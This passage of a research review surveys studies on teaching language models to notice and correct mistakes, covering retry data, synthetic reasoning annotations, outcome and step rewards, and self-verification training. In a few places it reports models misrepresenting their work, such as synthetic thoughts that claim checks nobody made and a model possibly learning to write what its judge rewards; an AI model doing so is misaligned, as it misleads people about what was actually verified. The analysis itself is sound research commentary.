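This fits the earlier argument that models carry on after an error because most errors in published text go uncorrected. In retry data, every error is followed by a correction, so a model that has learned this pattern will correct its own errors, even if it rarely makes them.

The example with the two boxes suggests another reason. In error-free solutions, a writer who names a quantity always has the numbers needed to calculate it. The model can therefore infer from the name that the quantity is ready to calculate, just as it infers from the expert's choice of a box that the prize is inside. Retry data breaks this link, so the model has to check whether the numbers are there to predict whether [BACK] or a calculation comes next. The experiment didn't test this explanation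 directly, but it tested whether the models could tell when a quantity was ready.

### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

Ye and colleagues also tested models that had been trained only on correct solutions. They trained a probe, a small add-on that reads a model's internal state, to predict whether the quantity just named was ready to be calculated, and it was right 99% of the time. A model can therefore learn a good deal about what an error looks like from training text that contains no errors.

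The 99% figure covers every quantity the researchers could have named, and most of those are easy to judge. When the model had just made its first mistake in a solution, the probe detected it only about 60% of the time. That is still impressive, because these are the cases the model got wrong.

The researchers then used the probe to repair solutions by deleting each sentence it flagged and having the model try again, up to ten times per solution. On the medium problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy from 78% to 80%, compared with about 95% for a model pretrained on retry data. A perfect detector, which used the right answer from the program, helped much more.

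Retrying a step until a detector accepts it tends to keep the errors that the detector misses. Suppose a model gets a difficult step wrong 90% of the time, and 40% of the wrong versions pass the detector. For every 100 attempts, 36 wrong versions and 10 right ones pass, so 78% of the accepted steps are still wrong. Beam search, a standard method that keeps several possible continuations and chooses the most likely one, made no noticeable difference, even with 32 continuations.

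Next, the researchers tried to teach correction to a model that had already finished pretraining on error-free text. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the model's original numbers unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The model had scored 91.8% before fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning on retry data at the 20% rate, average accuracy ranged from 85.2% to 92.9%, depending mostly on how many numbers the researchers added. Pretraining on the same kind of retry data gave 96.2%. Fine-tuning all of the model's numbers raised the average to 96.9%, but it used as much text as the original pretraining.

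Ye and colleagues suspect that correcting a mistake is harder than noticing one because the model must revise its internal plan for the solution. Their result is the best evidence so far that training only on finished text can leave a model without an ability. A model trained without corrections could detect many of its errors, but neither retrying nor light fine-tuning enabled it to fix them well. However, the experiment used a narrow setting with one kind of mistake, and ordinary web text contains some corrections.

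### Why did light fine-tuning work for Tsui?

Tsui also used LoRA, and it removed most of the blind spot. The results probably differ because Llama 3.1 had read corrections on the web, so the fine-tuning only had to strengthen a behavior it had already learned. The OLMo-2 checkpoints fit this explanation, since they corrected some errors before any post-training, but it is still an inference. A direct test would be to apply the same light fine-tuning to two models whose pretraining text differed only in whether it included corrections.

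The two experiments also differed in what the models had to correct. Tsui planted errors in problems that the model could often solve, while the models trained by Ye and colleagues had to repair their own errors on problems longer than any they had seen. When Tsui showed small web-trained models their own errors, the models corrected few of them. Light fine-tuning may therefore be enough for a web-trained model to start correcting easy errors, but not to become good at correcting hard ones. Ye and colleagues' advice to put corrections into pretraining could still be right for hard errors.

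### Do the mistakes have to be real?

The program could identify the wrong steps with certainty, but nobody has such a program for ordinary text. A language model could write the mistakes and corrections instead. Ye and colleagues decided against this because GPT-4 wasn't reliable enough in 2024. In one of their examples, GPT-4o could still describe its solution as correct after they told it that the first line contained a mistake.

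They tried a method that took much less work and required no understanding of the problem. They took a correct solution, copied the opening of a randomly chosen later step to an earlier position, and put [BACK] after it. The copied step is often a real mistake, because it depends on something the solution hasn't reached yet. But sometimes the step is already possible at that point, so [BACK] retracts a good step.

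The table gives accuracy on the medium problems with 23 operations, for the version in which the question comes before the facts.

| Rate of inserted mistakes | Real mistakes | Fake mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| 20% | 88.3% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 54.7% |

Ye and colleagues emphasise that a modest number of fake mistakes worked about as well as real ones. At the 10% rate, the fakes even gave a slightly higher average across all the tests. But at 50% the fakes did far more harm than good, probably because the model had read too many corrections of correct steps. The same habit of needless correction made models spoil right answers when researchers asked them to take a second look.

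So a training text can include some corrections that only look right and still be useful. It is much less clear how many it can include, or whether this holds for other kinds of problems.

### Writing the missing thoughts back in

Ruan and colleagues tried to restore missing background knowledge and reasoning, rather than deleted errors as retry data does. They cut mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a "latent thought" containing the knowledge and reasoning that might have led the author to write the passage. They then continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the pages with these thoughts added.

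Each thought was placed before or after its passage by coin toss. When the thought comes first, the model learns to think and then write. When it comes second, the model learns to infer the thinking behind a passage, so it can later take over the annotator's job.

On a set of competition maths problems, the model scored 25.4%. A model trained on the same pages without thoughts scored 5.7%, but its training repeated the pages about 16 times to match the total amount. Two other comparisons are therefore more informative. A model trained on new pages from the same collection, without repetition, scored 11.2%. Another, trained on versions of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to include detailed reasoning in the main text, scored 19.4%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from training on a stronger model's reasoning in any form. Keeping the thoughts separate from the page added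 another six points.

To reduce the dependence on a stronger model, Ruan and colleagues also had the small model improve its own thoughts. GPT-4o-mini annotated only a starter set of pages. After training on those, the small model wrote four candidate thoughts for each passage of a larger collection, and a formula gave each candidate a weight:

weight = *p*(thought) × *p*(passage | thought) / *q*(thought | passage)

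The first term is high when the thought is natural at that point in the page. The second is high when the thought makes the passage easy to predict. The division corrects for the fact that the model generates some thoughts more often than others after seeing the passage. If two thoughts differ only in that one makes the passage five times as likely, the procedure picks that one five times as often. The researchers then retrained the original model on the pages with the chosen thoughts, and repeated the process. Scores on the competition problems rose for three rounds. Scores on school maths problems fell over the rounds when the prompt included a few worked examples, but they stayed above those of models trained without thoughts.

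This formula doesn't measure whether a thought is true. A thought that includes a wrong approach can still get a high weight if it rejects that approach and arrives at the passage. But a thought that points out a mistake in the passage will get a low weight, because it makes the passage less likely. If the passage is wrong, the formula gives more weight to a thought that justifies the mistake. The method can therefore teach a model to reason towards what people publish, but it is badly suited to teaching the model to doubt what they publish.

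### How much of the gain comes from the thoughts?

Adding thoughts also makes the training text longer and more varied, which could help by itself. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of general web text. Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, wrote up to 32 explanations for each page, and the researchers inserted them between parts of the page. With these added, the small model predicted new web text as well as if it had trained on 1.80 times as many real pages.

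When Llama only reworded each page 32 times, the figure was 1.48. It rose to 1.64 when the researchers joined the reworded versions and the original page into one long document. Rewording pages and joining the versions therefore gave most of the benefit. Adding thoughts helped further, but Kim and colleagues say they are more concerned with thoughts than with rewording that the small model is simply learning from a more capable one.

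That worry is smaller in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), because the researchers continued the pretraining of Gemma 2 9B with thoughts written by the assistant version of the same model. They also tried more deliberately to include checking. Their "hidden thoughts" include recalled background knowledge and decisions, as those of Ruan and colleagues might, but also hesitation and searches for possible mistakes.

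On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, the base model scored 65.8%. It scored 67.3% after further training on scientific and mathematical pages, and 69.1% when hidden thoughts were added to those pages. Training with hidden thoughts still gave the higher score when Ishibashi and colleagues compared the models after equal numbers of training tokens. On the questions that GPT-4o rated hardest in science and mathematics, the score rose from 41.3% to 51.8%.

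Thoughts added to American legal opinions also helped with science and mathematics, where the score went from 64.0% to 68.3%. The same opinions without thoughts gave 66.2%. The model seems to have learned something general about working through a question. That could be checking, but it could just as well be a habit of recalling relevant facts before answering, and the exam can't tell the two apart. The questions came with worked examples in the same format as the training thoughts, which may also have helped the models trained on them. (This training used LoRA on a model that had already read the web, so it is another case of light training working on such a model, although not a test of self-correction.)

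### A check that happened and one that didn't

Two samples of hidden thoughts from Ishibashi and colleagues show how much invented checks can differ. One accompanies a proof about nested fields, which are number systems contained in one another. The thought contains a bad reason for the second half of the claim, then a question about whether it really follows from the definitions, and then a good reason. This is a real check because everything it needs is on the page and the model did the work by writing it out.

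The other thought accompanies a court's decision to black out commercially sensitive prices under a protective order. In it, the model writes that it will double-check whether any exceptions to the order apply, and concludes, "I don't think so, but it's always good to be thorough." The model had only a passage from the decision, so it couldn't have checked the order for exceptions. The court may have checked the order carefully, but the training text now presents a check that nobody made as satisfactorily completed.

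In mathematics, imitating a check can amount to performing it. But when a check depends on a document, a database or a measurement, text written without that source can only imitate the check badly. A model trained on many such imitations may learn to write as if it had checked, which is one of the faults the added text might have been expected to fix.

The annotators also knew how each passage turned out before they wrote the thoughts behind it, just as the model that answered "sugar cube" had its answer before it explained why the clues fitted. The author of a proof may have spent a week on an approach that failed, but an annotator who can see the finished proof has little reason to invent that week. The thought about fields, for example, goes wrong only briefly. Invented thoughts therefore probably contain fewer failed attempts than real ones, and those failures may not be the ones people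 actually run into. Ruan and colleagues are careful to describe their synthetic thoughts as a stand-in for human ones.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) went further in asking for checks. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, they prompted gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to add thoughts to web text, with verification steps and tool use, including web searches "to check facts". But the procedure they describe doesn't run any searches, so the model can only write what a search might look like. They then replaced all the labels, including those for verification and searching, with a single label for thinking.

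The same prompt has the annotator put names, dates and other details that nobody could guess into an introduction before the main text. A model then doesn't have to guess a date when it reaches it in the main text. But the annotator copied the date from the page, so the text now contains it twice and still doesn't show where the author found it.

The base model Llama 3 8B solved 15.6% of a set of school maths problems after further training on ordinary text, and 40.8% after further training on text with these thoughts added. The model trained on the added thoughts also gained more from later reinforcement learning on maths problems, rising to 71.6% while the other rose to 33.4%.

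Qwen3 8B, a stronger base model, fell from 90.7% on the school problems to 82.2% after training on ordinary text and to 63.9% after training on text with added thoughts. It recovered to 89.1% when Tan and colleagues followed the training on thoughts with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for continuing web pages in a way that matched the originals. A model that already reasons well can apparently get much worse by imitating another model's reasoning.

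### Judging an answer that might be wrong

Tan and colleagues also tried placing the check after the answer, which they call post-thinking. The model solves a problem, then writes a short critique of its solution and a verdict, "Correct" or "Incorrect". This avoids the main weakness of invented thoughts, because the model critiques an answer it actually gave, which may well be wrong.

In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate critiques by gpt-oss-120b. The researchers then tested its judgment by having it solve each problem eight times and pick the solution it judged best. This worked better than picking at random on MATH500, a set of competition problems (50.9% against 46.0%). It worked slightly worse than picking at random on two other sets, so although the model had learned to write critiques by imitating a good critic, it did not always judge well.

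In the last stage, the model was rewarded when its verdict on its answer agreed with a program that compared the answer with the correct one. After this training, using the verdicts to pick one of eight answers raised the MATH500 score from 52.3% to 60.9%. Taking the most common answer, which needs no verdicts, gave 63.1%. Giving solutions with better verdicts more weight in that vote gave 65.3%, so the verdicts added some information, though not much. On school problems, the model accepted 95.5% of its correct solutions but caught only 45.3% of the wrong ones.

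The critiques worked best when they checked the answer by a different method, such as putting a proposed value of *x* back into the equation. Critiques that solved the problem again could repeat the same steps and reach the same wrong answer.

### Did any of this make models more factual?

The experiments with added thoughts don't answer this. Ruan and colleagues tested mathematics and science, and Kim and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text and answered three sets of fairly simple questions. Ishibashi and colleagues used an exam that includes history and law, but its questions are multiple choice. A model can get better at picking from four options and still make up a court case when it has to write a paragraph.

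Tan and colleagues measured factual accuracy in an experiment that added no thoughts to the training text. A 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 continuations of each web page. gpt-oss-120b compared each continuation with what the human author had written and gave it a full mark if it contained no false statements, half a mark if it possibly contained some, and no marks if it definitely did. Training on these marks and on marks for general quality raised the average score on a set of factuality tests from 42.3 to 57.6. Ordinary training on the same collection of text gave 44.0.

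The same judge, gpt-oss-120b, also marked most of those tests, so the model may partly have learned to write what that judge scores well. The multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, didn't use the judge. On the version with one right answer per question, the score rose from 22.4% to 27.7%, a smaller but more trustworthy improvement. Rewarding general quality alone made the model's writing much better but left its average factuality score at 43.6.

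## Does rewarding correct answers produce checking?

Retry data and added thoughts give a model examples of checking to imitate. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so it provides no such examples. But training with it makes successful answers more likely, so if checking helps the model succeed, checking becomes more likely too.

Suppose a model checks its work in 1% of its answers, and a check raises its chance of being right from 20% to 40%. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 include a check, and 40 of those are right. The other 9,900 have no check, and 1,980 of them are right. So checks appear in 40 of the 2,020 right answers, or about 2%. If the model learns to imitate its right answers, it will check about twice as often as before. After seven such rounds, more than half of its answers will include a check.

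Rewarding correct answers can't reinforce checking in a model that never checks. If checks don't improve the answers, the reward won't favor them, though they could still become more common for other reasons. The reward applies to the whole answer, so a pointless "Wait" in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Step-level rewards are meant to fix this.

### A model that began to write "wait"

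The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without any example answers. They prompted the model to reason first and then answer, and rewarded it based only on whether the answer was right and in the required format.

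The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the procedure scored each one against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Ignoring format, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

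On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Guo and colleagues had deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning. They explain in the paper's supplement that human answers often omit explicit reflection and verification, so imitating them may keep a model from developing good ways to reason. This is very close to the complaint that finished text leaves out checking.

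The model also began to write more as if it were checking. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent over the course of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But the answers were also getting longer, which would raise the count even if checking took up the same share of the text. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and answers immediately became much longer, which may partly explain the late rise in "wait".

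The base model had also probably seen some checking before this training. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI models. To rule out copying from reasoning models, Guo and colleagues gave similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. After that training, it scored 22.3% on the same AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version. So a model can improve a lot under this kind of reward without having read a reasoning model's output. However, Qwen2-Math-7B had presumably read some people's corrections, and the scores measure accuracy, not checking.

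The reward didn't work on every model. In early experiments with two smaller base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, answers got longer but became repetitive, and AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. Guo and colleagues recommend using larger models. Since Qwen2-Math-7B is also small, what a model has already learned may matter as much as its size.

*SRPO* (Kuaishou's Kwaipilot team, 2025) publicly repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-32B and also found little checking early in training and more later. Training on mathematics alone produced careful rechecking of steps, whereas training on programming alone improved the programs but rarely led the model to write out any reasoning, including checks. The programming reward was at least as demanding, since a program had to pass every test to earn it. Perhaps written checks didn't raise the success rate on the programming problems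 enough for training to make them common.

### The same reward, two different models

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether a model must already do some checking before rewarding correct answers can make it check more. They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started with similarly low scores and trained for 250 steps with the same reward. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

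Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from around step 30, as it verified and backtracked more. Even before this training, it did both more often than Llama, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that these habits caused the difference in results.

The researchers therefore taught Llama the habits first, by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model they had asked to use particular habits. They then repeated the reinforcement learning. With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen had. It stayed at about 30–35% with two control sets, one with no reasoning and one with placeholder text as long as the real examples, so having more room to write was not enough.

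Llama did just as well when all of the example solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the right habits. This makes sense if the examples supply the habits and the reward selects for right answers, since the reward can only strengthen habits that appear in the model's attempts. When the examples showed all four habits the researchers studied, the reward strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backward from the target.

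Another experiment changed the pretraining text. The researchers searched OpenWebMath for documents that showed the four habits, and made a control set from documents that rarely showed them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets into questions, thoughts and answers without adding or removing the habits. The researchers continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other, each 8.3 million tokens long, then trained it on Countdown. Llama matched Qwen after training on the first set, but improved only a little after training on the control set.

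This is the most direct evidence that a shortage of checking in pretraining text can stop a model from learning to check later, even when checking would earn it more reward. It also suggests that the shortage is easy to fix. But both models were small, and Countdown suits checking unusually well, because trial and error is a natural way to play and a player can test any attempt with a short sum. Gandhi and colleagues expect the principle to hold in other fields, though perhaps with different habits.

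### When correction examples teach a model to leave its answer alone

A Countdown player can try again within a single answer. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) instead had a model finish its answer, then asked it to correct any error without saying whether there was one. On competition maths problems, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second.

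They first tried to improve this by fine-tuning the model on corrections made from its own answers. One training set contained only cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer. Another paired wrong answers with right ones generated separately. The table also includes their eventual solution, SCoRe. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Repaired | Spoiled |
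|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pairs, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

After training only on successful corrections, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones, as expected given that every first answer in its examples needed changing. Adding examples of right answers that stayed the same made the model less likely to change its answers, and in one case it stopped making corrections.

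One of the two problems Kumar and colleagues identify is that the examples contain the original model's errors, but fine-tuning changes which errors the model makes. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its new ones. The same thing happened with programs. A model trained on pairs was almost as good as SCoRe at repairing another model's code (59.8% against 60.6%), but when it revised its own code, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

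The other problem is that a model can do well in training by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't prevent this. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved, but the second was hardly better than the first, and the model soon stopped changing its answer.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns its reward for the second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can't simply move its improvement to the first answer, so it has to learn to revise. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

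bonus = α × (reward for the second attempt − reward for the first attempt)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The bonus adds α when the second attempt corrects a wrong answer, subtracts α when it spoils a right one, and is zero otherwise. With both the bonus and the first stage of training, the second attempt was 4.4 points better than the first. The gain fell to 2.6 points without the bonus and to 2.2 without the first stage. When the researchers rewarded a single attempt, as developers usually do, the model's first answers were the best of any version (61.8%), but its second answers were 2.4 points worse than its first.

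On mathematics problems, the model's accuracy fell 11.2 points between its first and second attempts before SCoRe training and rose 4.4 points after it. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers, so the model mainly learned when to leave its answer alone. On programming, the share of problems where it corrected a wrong answer nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%, perhaps because a fault in a short program is easier to find.

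### Training the check by itself

A developer can also reward checking directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models to judge whether their own answers to maths problems were right. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model couldn't score well by approving everything. For comparison, they trained the same models to solve the problems in the usual way.

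Training the smallest model to solve problems barely improved its ability to judge another model's solutions. Its accuracy at judging rose from 45.6% to 46.0% after training in solving, and to 62.3% after training in judging. In the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training had almost the same effect, raising accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8% and 69.5% respectively. Chen and colleagues conclude that better solving doesn't bring better checking, but their figures make this doubtful for larger models.

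More surprisingly, models trained only to judge answers became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. The largest model trained to judge averaged 38.4% on six sets of problems, against 38.9% for the one trained to solve, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave 40.3%. The models trained to judge also recovered more often when GPT-4.1 had planted mistakes in a half-finished solution, which suggests that they had learned to use their judgment while solving.

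Rewarding the verdict teaches a model to say that something is wrong, but gives it little guidance on where the mistake is. Mistakes are easier to find with a correct solution to compare against, so Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, showed a copy of Qwen3-8B the correct solution and had it criticise an attempt. They then trained another copy, which couldn't see the solution, to give the same criticism.

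At test time, this second copy criticised each attempt and the solver revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On maths problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved, accuracy was 27.4% with the trained critic and about 21% with an untrained one. On its hardest science problems, accuracy was 1.5% with no critic, 2.1% with an untrained critic and 21.0% with the trained one. Rewarding the verdict alone helped very little. These results show that training can improve the ability to check, but a program called the critic after every attempt, so they don't show whether a model would start a check on its own.

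Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver to use the critic's feedback, starting from a version that ordinary outcome rewards could no longer improve. Learning to correct mistakes seems to have helped the solver avoid them, as its accuracy on the hard maths problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on first attempts, before any feedback.

### How often does a second look change the answer?

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "Wait", and keep reasoning. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what this extra reasoning achieves. The researchers collected 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and used another model to find each point where the reasoning reached a candidate answer. They called the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection.

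More than 90% of the reflections ended with the same answer as before, or with another correct one. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because most first answers were right and even a perfect checker would only confirm those. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. So about 19% of its first answers were wrong, and continuing corrected a modest share of them, roughly a fifth, after subtracting any right answers that became wrong.

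Kang and colleagues also left out any check made before the first complete answer, such as correcting a wrong sum halfway through, which would show up only as a better first answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) examines that earlier part of the trace and also gives reason for doubt. When the first step of the reasoning was wrong, the final answer was likely to be wrong too. Hard problems would explain some of this pattern, because they make both errors more common. But the model wrote about as much after a first step that was enough to reach the right answer as it did after a wrong one, so the amount of further reasoning bore little relation to how much the problem needed.

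Kang and colleagues compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. In the smaller model, first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1. In the larger one, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning therefore did little to make later reflection more useful in these models. Both had already learned from long reasoning traces, so the comparison doesn't show how the reward would affect a base model.

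Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues cut reasoning traces off after one to six answers and trained ordinary models on them, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Models trained on traces with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Perhaps a long trace teaches several routes to the same solution. This could also be why DeepSeek-R1's traces work so well as training text. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after fine-tuning on R1's traces, compared with 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning.

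Replacing confirmations with real corrections didn't help. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training problems whose traces included a corrected answer, from none to all. In every version, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4–6% of the time. One of these models was Llama 3.1 8B. Tsui had mostly removed its blind spot for planted errors, but here it had to correct its own errors on much harder problems.

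### When does "Wait" mark a real check?

A real check must be able to show that an answer is wrong. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, the model had to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. It multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, and got 24 and the correct remainder, 3. The second calculation could give a different result from the first, and the model changed its answer when it did.

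Guo and colleagues' most famous example is less convincing. While solving an equation with nested square roots, DeepSeek-R1-Zero writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides, as it did the first time. The published extract ends before the model finds a mistake or does anything differently. It may have done so later, but the exclamation alone isn't evidence that it checked its work.

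A model can also check its work without saying so. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it stopped commenting and tried one combination after another until it reached the target. Someone counting correction markers would wrongly conclude that it had stopped checking as it got better at the game.

A better test is to vary whether the step before the "Wait" is correct and compare how often the model approves it, or to remove the reflection and see whether the final answer changes. If the model approves correct and incorrect steps equally often, its reflection gives no information about whether a step is correct, however careful it sounds.

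Many real models will fall in between. The model that Tan and colleagues trained to judge its own answers accepted nearly all of its right answers to school problems, but also more than half of its wrong ones. Its approval therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.75. If 80% of its answers are right, about 87% of the answers it approves will be right. The check helps, but probably less than a reader would expect from the words "I have verified this".

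## What does grading each step of the reasoning teach?

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it misses a wrong step when that answer is right. Process supervision scores every step of the reasoning, so it can catch these errors. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model calculated that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks because 12 is correct. Process supervision marks the 6 masks a day as correct and the sentence about days as wrong.

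If the model had got the days right but worked out 6 × 2 as 14, it would have received no outcome reward, even for correctly finding 6 masks a day. Step scores would have shown where it went wrong.

Right answers with a wrong step behind them are rare on easy problems and common on hard ones. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts look for the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions by Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% of those to school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% in the hardest set of olympiad-level problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines similar shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that outcome rewards encourage models to guess an answer and test it, for the same reason that right-or-wrong grading discourages "I don't know". (A model that really tests its guess has done a check,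 so what is missing there is the derivation.)

### Choosing an answer or changing the model

A step grader, also called a process reward model, is usually a language model that reads a solution and estimates, after each step, the probability that the step is correct. People first label the steps of many solutions, and training raises the probability that the grader gives to their labels. One way to score a whole solution is to multiply the step probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of about 82%. If one of them drops to 20%, the score drops to about 17%.

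A developer can have a model write many solutions and use the grader to pick the best. This can improve the answers a lot, but it leaves the model unchanged, so the model will make the same mistakes when the grader isn't there. The developer can also use the grader's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the model and so could teach it a habit of checking.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried both uses on school maths problems. They had people mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions and trained a step grader on these labels. They also trained an outcome grader, which learned only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Their 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. The last column of the table gives the share of right answers whose reasoning contained a wrong step.

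| How the model learned | How the system chose its answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From solutions written by people | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From solutions written by people | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From solutions written by people | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

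Models trained to imitate people's finished solutions got about as many answers right as models rewarded for right answers, and made far fewer wrong steps. A grader trained only on final-answer labels did almost as well as one trained on step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a valid step is easier than working out the answer internally. The figures for wrong steps are rough, because each comes from only 200 problems and the raters often disagreed.

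To see what the model had learned, the researchers had it write a single solution to each problem, with no grader choosing among several. After training to imitate people, it got 41.1% of the problems wrong. Further training reduced this to 35.0% when it used the model's own right answers, 34.4% when it used steps the step grader preferred, and 31.2% when it used solutions the outcome grader preferred. In this experiment, step grading improved the model's own answers no more than checking the final number did, though the step grader had few labels to learn from.

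The grader's scores were also useful for deciding when to abstain. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger attempt, made at OpenAI. Its data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to competition maths problems. The labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data stopped at the first negative step. They mostly saw wrong solutions that the current grader had rated highly. In smaller experiments, selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

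The resulting grader chose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each problem by a version of GPT-4, and the chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent American exams in maths, physics and chemistry, the step grader's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome grader and 61.3% for the most common answer. The step and outcome graders had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller comparison on identical solutions. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference between the two kinds of grading because they had far fewer labels.

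OpenAI's researchers deliberately did not use the step grader to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results are good evidence that a step grader can find a right solution among many, but they don't show whether step grading makes a model check its own work.

### Labels without people

Labelling steps by hand is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues used experts with doctoral-level mathematical knowledge and a reference solution to compare against, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts agreed on the first error.

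In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) graded steps without the labellers. They cut a solution off after the step in question, had a model finish it eight times, and compared the results with the known answer. If at least one was right, the step counted as good. Using the resulting grader as a reward raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, while an outcome grader raised it to 81.8%. On competition problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with the step grader and to 31.3% with the outcome grader. The model answered on its own, so step rewards improved the model itself, though only by about two points more than outcome grading.

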